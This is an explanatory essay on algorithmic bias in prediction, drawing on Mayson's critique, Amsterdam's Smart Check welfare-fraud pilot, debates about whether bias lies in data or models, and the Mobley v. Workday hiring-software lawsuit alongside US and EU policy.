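Mayson concludes that any accurate method will reproduce past inequality in its predictions, whether a computer or a judge applies it. Developers can trade one kind of disparity for another but cannot remove them all.

Arrest data support the second premise well. In 2017 the arrest rate for Black Americans was at least twice the rate for White Americans in every category except drink-driving, liquor-law violations and drunkenness. For murder and robbery it was about seven times as high. Mayson distinguishes distortion in the records from a real difference in offending caused by social and economic inequality. Marijuana arrests are a clear case of distortion, because Black and White Americans use the drug at about the same rate. Mayson takes no position on whether the gap in arrests for violent crime reflects distortion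 or a real difference in offending.

The third premise is too strong for an imperfect model. Suppose 400 people in group A and 300 in group B really are able, and half of each group has a certificate.

| | Able, with certificate | Able, without certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| Group B | 225 of 500 | 75 of 500 |

A model that uses only the certificate gives a score of 0.525 to people who have one and 0.175 to everyone else. The certificate is informative about ability, but both groups have the same average score, 0.35. The inequality appears in the errors instead, since the scores are on average too low for group A and too high for group B. This supports Mayson's weaker claim about exchanging disparities. A perfect model would reproduce the whole difference between the groups, with averages of 0.40 and 0.30. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding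 Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, observes that accurate sorting reproduces an existing pattern in ways that more random procedures would not.

The argument also takes the predicted event as given. Mayson calls the choice of event the key to racial disparity and would stop using "any arrest" as a target. If the data cannot fairly represent serious crime, Mayson thinks officials should stop predicting it. This standard is demanding because it applies equally to a judge's guess about who is dangerous, so some bail decisions would need another basis.

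One of three popular remedies Mayson rejects is removing race and everything closely correlated with it from a model's data. Mayson, who worked as a public defender in New Orleans, recalls that police there arrested Black men constantly for trivial things, so three past arrests were weak evidence about a Black man but strong evidence about a White man. A model without data on race would treat the two men alike and overstate the Black man's risk relative to the White man's.

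Another remedy is to equalise error rates. This might require classing White defendants as "high risk" at, for example, a 15 per cent chance of rearrest and Black defendants at 25 per cent. Someone with a 20 per cent chance would then be "high risk" only if he were White. Mayson argues that this abandons risk assessment, which should give people with the same risk the same score. The objection is weaker if the label is distorted, because two people with the same chance of arrest may then have different chances of offending. Mayson replies that the size of the distortion is usually unknown, so nobody can tell how far to adjust the thresholds.

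The last remedy is to return to human judgement, which Mayson expects to be at least as unequal and harder to inspect.

### Using predictions to help

Even if predictions are unequal, officials need not treat people worse because of them. Mayson proposes that officials should usually respond to high risk with support instead of detention. Someone wrongly flagged as high risk would then get help they did not need, which is much less harmful than locking up someone who would have committed no crime.

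Support may reduce crime. Mayson cites an estimate that ten more community non-profits per 100,000 residents lower a city's murder rate by 9 per cent and its violent crime rate by 6 per cent. But the estimate is for whole cities, and Mayson acknowledges that there is little evidence about what works for individuals. Label bias is also still harmful when predictions are used to offer support, but it reverses who loses, because a group whose need the label understates will get less help, as happened at the hospital.

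A more radical criticism is that better models do not address the causes of inequality. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many scholars argue that technical solutions to historical and social problems obscure who is responsible, and that a narrow choice of remedies can displace structural reform. The entry also criticizes the slogan "bias in, bias out" for blaming only the data. That criticism does not apply to Mayson, who blames the nature of prediction and calls for changes in how officials respond to risk.

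A new label can get a sick patient into a care programme this year, while reforming access to health care may take decades. The critics are right that the label does not give anyone transport to a clinic or time off work. Their criticism is strongest when an organisation uses a repair as a reason to avoid reform. The encyclopedia warns of this danger but does not estimate how often it happens.

Philosophers also disagree about why someone who did not cause an inequality should avoid adding to it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Hellman thinks we have a moral reason not to compound an injustice that someone has suffered, though other reasons can outweigh it. Eidelson is more concerned with the future effects of patterns that undermine people's equal status. If schooling explains the hiring firm's records, both views give the firm a reason to care about the people it rejects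 from group B. The views may differ over someone in group A who went to an equally bad school. Hellman's reason would still apply if the schooling was unjust, but Eidelson's may not, because rejecting that person does not add to the inequality between the groups.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to fix a model before relying on it and let outsiders examine the results. The city's caseworkers check every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records and visit people's homes unannounced. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of applications with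 errors.

Smart Check used 15 features, including applicants' assets and whether they had claimed benefits before. Amsterdam left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that could reveal them. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city also admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

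The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30 per cent more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

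| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The disparity is reversed on the last measure.

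The table also implies that staff judged 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the others to need investigation. As in the hiring example, this difference could come from the applications or from the staff who judged them. The "wrongly flagged" figures all depend on those judgements, so the city could not tell how much of the disparity was structural.

In their own screening, the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, whereas the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and foreigners. The model had therefore not simply copied the caseworkers' choice of whom to investigate. It could still have learned a bias from the labels, which recorded the results of investigations.

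To repair the disparity, the city changed how much each training case counted. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. For the remaining cases it did the reverse. The hiring firm could do something similar by counting each "good" record in group A as 7/8 of a record and each one in group B as 7/6. Both groups would then have 350 good records:

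400 × 7/8 = 300 × 7/6 = 350.

Reweighting uses the same calculation whether the managers were biased or the schools were unequal, so it removes a difference from the data without showing whether that difference was an error.

On the earlier applications, reweighting largely closed the gap in needless investigations between Western and non-Western nationalities. But it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong and increased the disadvantage to full-time parents, a group the city had not checked. The impossibility theorem rules out equality on certain measures at once, but a more accurate model could still reduce several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the theorem when it calls such trade-offs between measures mathematically guaranteed.

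The city was encouraged, and wrote in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model in a live pilot. The disparities reversed, with women now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants. The model also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The Pulitzer Center reports an estimated cost of €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

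Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low, because cases worth investigating were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. That would explain the extra investigations but not why the disparities changed direction. Chance may have contributed to that change. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men and 18.3 per cent of the women, the 3.3-point gap would have a margin of error of about 3.6 points.

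Design repairs may still work, despite one failed pilot. Amsterdam reweighted its old labels, whereas the hospital algorithm's manufacturer replaced the label and could check the result against records of illness. The city could have had several people judge a random sample of applications without seeing the applicant's nationality, which would have helped show whether the labels were biased. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and refine the model. After stopping the pilot, the city went back to caseworkers whose screening it had found to be biased, so the unequal treatment continued.

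Changing the model could not have resolved some of the critics' complaints. An advisory council that included welfare recipients opposed the project in March 2022, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. One member, Anke van der Vliet, and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a model would use prediction to help people, as Mayson recommends, but records of past applications would not identify those who had never applied.

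## How far the bias belongs to the model

Amsterdam's critics could have blamed the old investigations, the model or the officials who chose its cut-off. Saying that a bias belongs to a model can also mean different things: that the model causes a disparity, that the model itself is biased, or that its makers should answer for the harm. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a model can cause a disparity that nobody could have foreseen, and a company can be liable for a disparity that came from its customers' records.

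### Four versions of one selection

The cause of the disparity is easy to trace in the postcode example. A model trained on the managers' biased verdicts gave everyone in the north a score of 0.38 and everyone in the south 0.32. With a cut-off of 0.35, the firm selected only people from the north, where 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B lived.

Now suppose the firm replaces the cut-off with a lottery in which each applicant's chance of selection equals their score. The model and its labels stay the same, but the selection rates become:

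Group A: 0.8 × 0.38 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 36.8 per cent.

Group B: 0.2 × 0.38 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 33.2 per cent.

If the managers had instead recorded everyone's ability correctly, both areas would score 0.40, and the groups would fare alike under either rule.

| Labels | Cut-off of 0.35 | Lottery weighted by score |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' biased verdicts | A 80%, B 20%: gap of 60 points | A 36.8%, B 33.2%: gap of 3.6 points |
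| Correct records of ability | A 100%, B 100%: no gap | A 40%, B 40%: no gap |

The gap would not exist without the biased labels, but the decision rule determines its size. The lottery also selects fewer people, about 700 instead of 1,000, but this explains little of the difference in the gap. If the firm raised everyone's chances by the same proportion until it selected 1,000, the gap would still be only 5.1 points.

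Correcting the labels alone would remove all 60 points, and switching to the lottery alone would remove 56.4, so the two shares add up to 194 per cent. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, makes the shares add up to 100 per cent by averaging the effect of each change over the orders in which the firm could make them. Changing the rule removes nothing more if the firm has already corrected the labels, while correcting the labels after changing the rule removes only the last 3.6 points. The averages are 31.8 points (53 per cent) for the labels and 28.2 (47 per cent) for the rule.

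These figures depend on the choice of lottery. A lottery that gave everybody the same chance would remove all 60 points by itself and make the split 50–50, even though the original selection had not changed. So no single percentage is correct. But the firm can work out what a particular change would do, which is usually what it needs to know.

Training narrowed the disparity between the two groups, although the table does not show this. The managers' approval rates were 10 points apart, but the model's average scores are only 3.6 points apart because postcode is an imperfect guide to group. The cut-off then widened the disparity. If a software company supplies scores and the firm chooses the cut-off, the company can truthfully say that its scores are less unequal than the firm's own records, but if the company supplies finished recommendations, the cut-off is part of its product.

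### The dispute between LeCun and Gebru

In June 2020, Twitter users shared a picture in which a program for sharpening blurred photographs had turned an easily recognisable Barack Obama into a white man with blue eyes. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that the program made everyone look white because its training pictures mainly showed white people, and that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, objected to reducing the harms of machine learning to biased datasets.

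LeCun's imagined experiment would show that the data can change whose faces the program draws, but not that the data alone decide it. Suppose that 80 per cent of the training faces that could match a blurred picture are white. A program that returns the most probable face will return a white one every time, while a program that picks a matching face at random will pick a white one 80 per cent of the time.

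*Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) describes a case in which the data were not at fault. In the 2020–21 school year, school boards around Toronto assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order but had not hired enough teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. Alphabetical order can sort people by race because surnames are unevenly distributed across racial groups. In the 2000 US census, 6.8 per cent of Asian and Pacific Islander people had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75 per cent of White people.

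The list of names was accurate, so the data had no errors to fix. The boards could have changed their procedure instead, by drawing lots. Stinson contrasts this case with an exam hall where almost all of the roughly 80 students in the last alphabetical section were Asian. The sorting did them no harm because they had the same desks, paper and lighting as the other students.

Standard machine learning methods can also produce a disparity from accurate data. Stinson describes work by Ghadiri and colleagues on *k*-means, which divides cases into *k* clusters by choosing centres as close as possible to the cases overall. In an invented example of the problem, 500 people live at kilometre 0 of a road, 500 at kilometre 10, and a minority of 50 at kilometre 30. A planner wants to place two clinics so as to minimise the total distance people travel.

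The plan with the least total travel puts the clinics at kilometres 0 and 10. The minority then travels the entire total of 50 × 20 = 1,000 kilometres. Putting a clinic at kilometre 30 would leave only one for the other 1,000 people, who would travel at least 5,000 kilometres in total. But if the planner minimised the average journey of whichever group is worse off, each group would get a clinic nearby. Ghadiri and colleagues made a similar change to the objective of *k*-means, and their version gave each group its own cluster.

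This example shows that a developer who chooses an objective is choosing how to weigh one group's interests against another's. The original plan may still be just, since it saves far more travel than it adds.

Stinson's main real-world example is the grading of British school-leavers in 2020, when A-level exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. An algorithm adjusted the grades that teachers had given. On average, grades rose at fee-paying schools and fell at state schools in poor neighbourhoods. The algorithm could not predict an A*, the top grade, for anyone at a school where no student had earned one before. Some students dropped from A* to C and lost university places.

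Stinson argues that the fault lay in making individuals' grades follow their school's record so closely, not in the training data, which included every school's past results. The rule would have done much less damage if schools' past results had been similar, so the algorithm and an unequal school system together caused the disparity. Unlike the hiring managers' verdicts, the school records could produce this disparity even if they were accurate.

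### Amplification, compression and training choices

In 2021 the machine learning researcher Sara Hooker also argued that bias is not only a data problem. In a passage quoted by Stinson, she writes that choices such as a model's architecture and training objective "express a preference for final model behavior". Developers already accept that these choices affect behavior when they compare designs by their accuracy on test data. If a design affects which cases a model gets right, it can also affect which people receive correct results.

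The clearest evidence that the data do not explain all of the bias is bias amplification, in which a model's outputs are more unequal than its labels. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) gives the example of a classifier that labelled 85 per cent of animals on grass as dogs because it relied on the grass. The survey traces the problem to Zhao and colleagues. In their *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), women made up about 67 per cent of the people cooking in the training pictures, but about 84 per cent of the people a trained model identified as cooking.

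Amplification can happen because a model that is rewarded for accuracy has good reason to guess the more common answer whenever a picture is unclear. Suppose that 60 of 90 cooking pictures show women, and that the person's sex is clear in half of the women's pictures and half of the men's. The model gets those 45 right, which gives 30 women and 15 men. It answers "woman" for the other 45, so its total is 75 women out of 90, or 83 per cent. In general, if *p* is the majority's share and *u* is the share of unclear pictures,

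majority's share of the outputs = *p* + *u*(1 − *p*).

A model with clearer evidence therefore amplifies less, even if its training labels stay the same. A developer could also stop the amplification by having the model guess at random in the unclear cases, in proportion to the labels, but the model would then get only 5/9 of those cases right instead of 2/3. Zhao and colleagues instead constrained the model's predictions as a group, which reduced amplification by more than 40 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy.

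The survey suggests defining algorithmic bias as bias that a model amplifies or introduces. By that definition, a model that exactly copies a prejudiced manager's decisions has no algorithmic bias. The definition is useful for measuring how much bias a developer's choices add, but it would be a poor standard for deciding whether to use the model.

Compression can add a disparity after training. Developers compress a neural network, for example by deleting many of its connections, so that it can run on cheaper devices. In experiments that Hooker and colleagues published in 2020, compression barely changed overall accuracy but caused many more errors on a small subset of images, and it disproportionately reduced accuracy on images with under-represented features. Average accuracy can hide such damage. If a group makes up 2 per cent of the images and the model's accuracy for it falls from 90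 to 60 per cent, overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 percentage points.

A model can end up with the opposite bias to the people who produced its data. For example, when loan officers are stricter with a group they disfavour, the loans they approve make that group look safer than it is. *Bias In, Bias Out? Evaluating the Folk Wisdom* (2019), an economics paper, calls this "bias reversal" and gives police searches as another possible case. The reversal there depends on bias affecting whom the police search but not what they record, so a firm cannot rely on it when its labels are the biased decisions themselves.

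*Biased Programmers?* (2020) reports a field experiment in which about 400 engineers wrote programs to predict mathematics scores. The researchers randomly varied the engineers' training data, incentives and advice. Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with less implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. But about a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour, because they worked harder and responded more to incentives when they had better data.

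More recent experiments confirm that developers can change a model's results without collecting new data. Ali and colleagues (2025) did this by changing the rule for merging ratings, Isley and colleagues (2026) by changing the choice of features, and Parikh and colleagues (2026) by changing the training method.

LeCun was therefore right that data are often the most effective thing to change, but a model can be biased even when its data are not.

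### Whether a model has a bias or reports one

People can agree about what caused a disparity and still disagree about whether the model is biased. A historian studying the managers could correctly read the hiring model's score of 0.32 for the south as meaning that they approved about 32 per cent of the people there. But the firm is wrong to read the same score as the chance that an applicant from the south can do the job, because that chance is 40 per cent.

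In statistics, a model is biased only relative to something it is supposed to estimate. The table compares the model's average scores with the managers' verdicts and with ability.

| | Average score | Approved by the managers | Able to do the job | Error as an estimate of approval | Error as an estimate of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 36.8% | 40% | 40% | −3.2 points | −3.2 points |
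| Group B | 33.2% | 30% | 40% | +3.2 points | −6.8 points |

The model's scores are too favourable to group B as estimates of the managers' verdicts, but too low for both groups as estimates of ability, especially for group B. The historian and the firm can therefore give different answers about the model without contradicting each other.

The bias exists in the model as well as in the labels. Suppose the firm sells its model to another firm in the same city, whose managers have always been fair. The buyer would also select everyone in the north and nobody in the south. Nothing in the buyer's records explains this, so the pattern must have come with the model. But if the buyer were in a city where both groups were spread evenly between north and south, the model would select half of each group. The higher score for the north is therefore part of the model, but whether it disadvantages group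 B depends on where people live.

In a 2020 paper on algorithmic bias, Gabbrielle Johnson compares biased programs to people with implicit bias. A manager may sincerely believe that men and women are equally able and still judge women's applications more harshly. Johnson argues that the bias can lie in how the manager gets from what they notice about a person to a judgement, even if the manager has no hidden belief that women are less able.

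A simple program can work in the same way. A nearest-neighbour program scores a new applicant by finding the most similar past applicants and copying the most common verdict on them. It stores individual cases and a rule for measuring similarity, but no statement about any group. If the past verdicts were harsher on women, and the features make women similar to one another, the program will give women harsher verdicts too. Johnson concludes that people and programs can have biases with the same structure, and that in both they can emerge from ordinary ways of processing information. There may therefore be no suspicious belief or explicit rule that could be deleted to remove the bias.

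The comparison explains how a program could have a bias that nobody wrote into it. It is weaker as an argument that programs do wrong. A manager who learns about an implicit bias can feel ashamed of it, watch for it and apologise. We blame people partly because they can respond in these ways, and the nearest-neighbour program cannot. Stinson also points out that Johnson considers only biased datasets, so the comparison leaves open whether a program can be biased when its data are not.

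The opposing view is that only people and institutions discriminate, and that "biased algorithm" is shorthand for what they do with an algorithm. According to Stinson, many defenders of this view think calling an algorithm biased is a category mistake, because algorithms are mathematics and mathematics is neutral. Stinson replies that they use the word "algorithm" too narrowly. A bare logical operation cannot be biased, but computer scientists usually mean a set of rules for a particular task, and the same rules can be fair for one task and discriminatory for another.

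Bias can belong to a method even if the method does harm only where people choose to use it. A critic could object that Stinson has conceded otherwise, because if alphabetical order is harmless in an exam hall but harmful in a queue for teachers, the fault seems to lie in the human decision to use it for the queue. But the same reasoning would imply that a staircase is never an obstacle to wheelchair users, and that only the decision to put it at an entrance is. People normally say that both are obstacles, and they need both claims to decide what to rebuild and whom to complain to.

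Some philosophers apply moral terms to objects more broadly. Liao and Huebner, whom Stinson discusses, call a thing oppressive if it is biased in the same direction as an oppressive system, was partly produced by that system, and helps to keep the system going. One of Stinson's examples is an automatic soap dispenser that works poorly for people with dark skin because its sensor relies on light reflected from the hand. By this standard, the hiring model could be oppressive if group B suffers wider discrimination, even though the model has no intentions.

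Much of the remaining disagreement is about words. Both sides can accept that the model gives lower scores to equally able people in group B, that it would keep doing so after the prejudiced managers left, and that blaming the model would be pointless. Neither view determines who should compensate the people harmed.

### Responsibility without intent

Stinson distinguishes where a bias is located from who is responsible for it. People can collect a biased dataset without being careless, and a programmer with good intentions can still build an unfair model.

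Stinson borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which is being unaware of a risk one should have noticed. Stinson considers a 2016 paper that claimed to predict "criminality" from photographs of faces to be a clear case of negligence. Its training data consisted of photographs of convicted people and of others, and there was already plenty of evidence that police and courts often treat suspects unequally. The Toronto school boards are a harder case because they did not mean to disadvantage Chinese-Canadian pupils, but someone might have asked what would happen to pupils with surnames late in the alphabet if there were too few teachers.

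Responsibility is harder to assign when several organisations are involved. An employer may not know how its hiring software works, and the software's maker may never see whom the employer hires, so each can blame the other. An American court is now considering such a case.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software, and that every application failed. He submitted one application at 12.55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

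The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, decided which claims could continue. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they make a plausible case. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley argued that Workday knew about the effects of its tools, but Lin held that awareness of unequal effects is not intent, much as the Supreme Court had held in *Feeney*. Mobley may ask to restore these claims if evidence of intent emerges.

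The disparate impact claims, which do not require intent, survived. Workday argued that the federal laws did not apply to it because it only sells software. Those laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer, and Lin found that Workday could plausibly be an agent because its customers had allegedly handed it part of the job of rejecting applicants. A company that makes spreadsheet software would not be an agent if an employer used the software to filter out older workers, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Lin rejected the separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that Workday finds candidates for employers.

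During the hearing, Lin asked about a company that sells employers a tool, knowing but not telling them that it screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the seller could not be liable as an agent, it seemed nobody would be. Lin also wrote that treating software differently from human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". The court asks what task the employer delegated and to whom, which avoids the question of whether a model can discriminate.

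Lin found it plausible that the software caused a disparity. She pointed to Mobley's more than 100 rejections, some of them at night, and to his allegations that Workday's tools learned from biased data and relied on pymetrics and personality tests. The rejections alone would be weak evidence at a trial, because they do not show how the tools scored younger or White applicants with similar qualifications, and because an employer can reject applicants automatically with a simple rule that involves no machine learning.

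In May 2025, the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and were denied employment recommendations. Workday suggested that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the alleged scale of the discrimination was no reason to withhold notice of the case. The standard at this stage is low, and the only direct consequence is that the court may notify people who might want to join. They had until March 7, 2026 to join, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from lawyers for the plaintiffs. Workday can later ask the court to break up the group.

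The order also shows that the parties agree on little about what the software does. Workday says its Candidate Skills Match tool compares the skills in a job advertisement with those in an application and rates the match, for example as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can switch it off. Such a tool need not learn from past hiring decisions, so any disparity in its ratings might not come from prejudiced labels. Mobley alleges that another tool, the Workday Assessment Connector, learns which candidates an employer disfavours and recommends fewer people like them. If so, it would copy biased decisions much as the model in the hiring example does. Workday says this tool only connects employers to other companies' AI.

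The plaintiffs may have trouble finding out which account is right. They asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests, which could make discrimination by algorithm easier to prove. But according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the data from disclosure.

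By then Mobley had three more named co-plaintiffs and new claims, some under California law. On June 22, 2026, Lin allowed the California claims to continue for applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that California law makes an agent like Workday directly liable for its own conduct, so the plaintiffs do not first have to show that its customers are liable.

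Lin also let one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, argue that the software can use medical leave and similar patterns as proxies for illness. Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans without assessing the evidence, because the plaintiffs had added the claim without permission.

Workday denies all the claims. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), it said its technology looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits, and that its tests confirm the tools do not harm protected groups. Ignoring protected traits would not rule out a disparity, because other features can carry the same information. The tests would be better evidence if outsiders could examine them.

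In July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The rulings up to that point concern who can sue, whom they can sue and on what grounds, and none found that Workday's software discriminates.

### Federal policy and the EU's duty to examine data

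Private lawsuits like Mobley's have become more important because the US government has turned against disparate-impact claims. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Section 4 directs agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of statutes and regulations that impose it, including the main federal law on employment discrimination. The order also required the attorney general and the head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to review pending cases that relied on such liability.

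Pinto Brown PLLC's *Federal Court Grants Class Certification in Workday AI Case* describes Trump's executive order as directing agencies to stop all disparate-impact enforcement, which is stronger than the order's wording. The firm is right that the order does not cover lawsuits between private parties. Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute in 1991, and a president cannot repeal a statute by executive order. Judge Lin certified the age claim against Workday about three weeks after Trump signed the order.

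The Commission had filed a brief supporting Mobley earlier in the case. But even before the order, it had not brought its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). An applicant who suspects a biased model therefore has to learn that the employer used one and then find a lawyer.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to check their data for bias before anyone complains. Article 10 covers the data used to train and test high-risk systems, which include many systems for hiring and for assessing people's credit. Providers must examine these data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses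 such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act does not specify how to examine the data. Ceccon and colleagues call current policy on managing bias rather vague and warn that this leaves developers unsure what the law requires. They propose a "Data Bias Profile", a set of measurements of under-representation, label bias and proxies that a developer can calculate from the dataset alone. They present it as a first version for others to build on.

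Such a profile could help a developer see that a dataset is risky, for instance because its features reveal a protected attribute and its labels differ sharply between groups. It could not show that the labels are wrong, since prejudiced managers and unequal schools can produce the same records. Examining the data would also miss the effect of the cut-off. The Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to fundamental rights, which a developer could not do properly without testing the decisions as well as the data.
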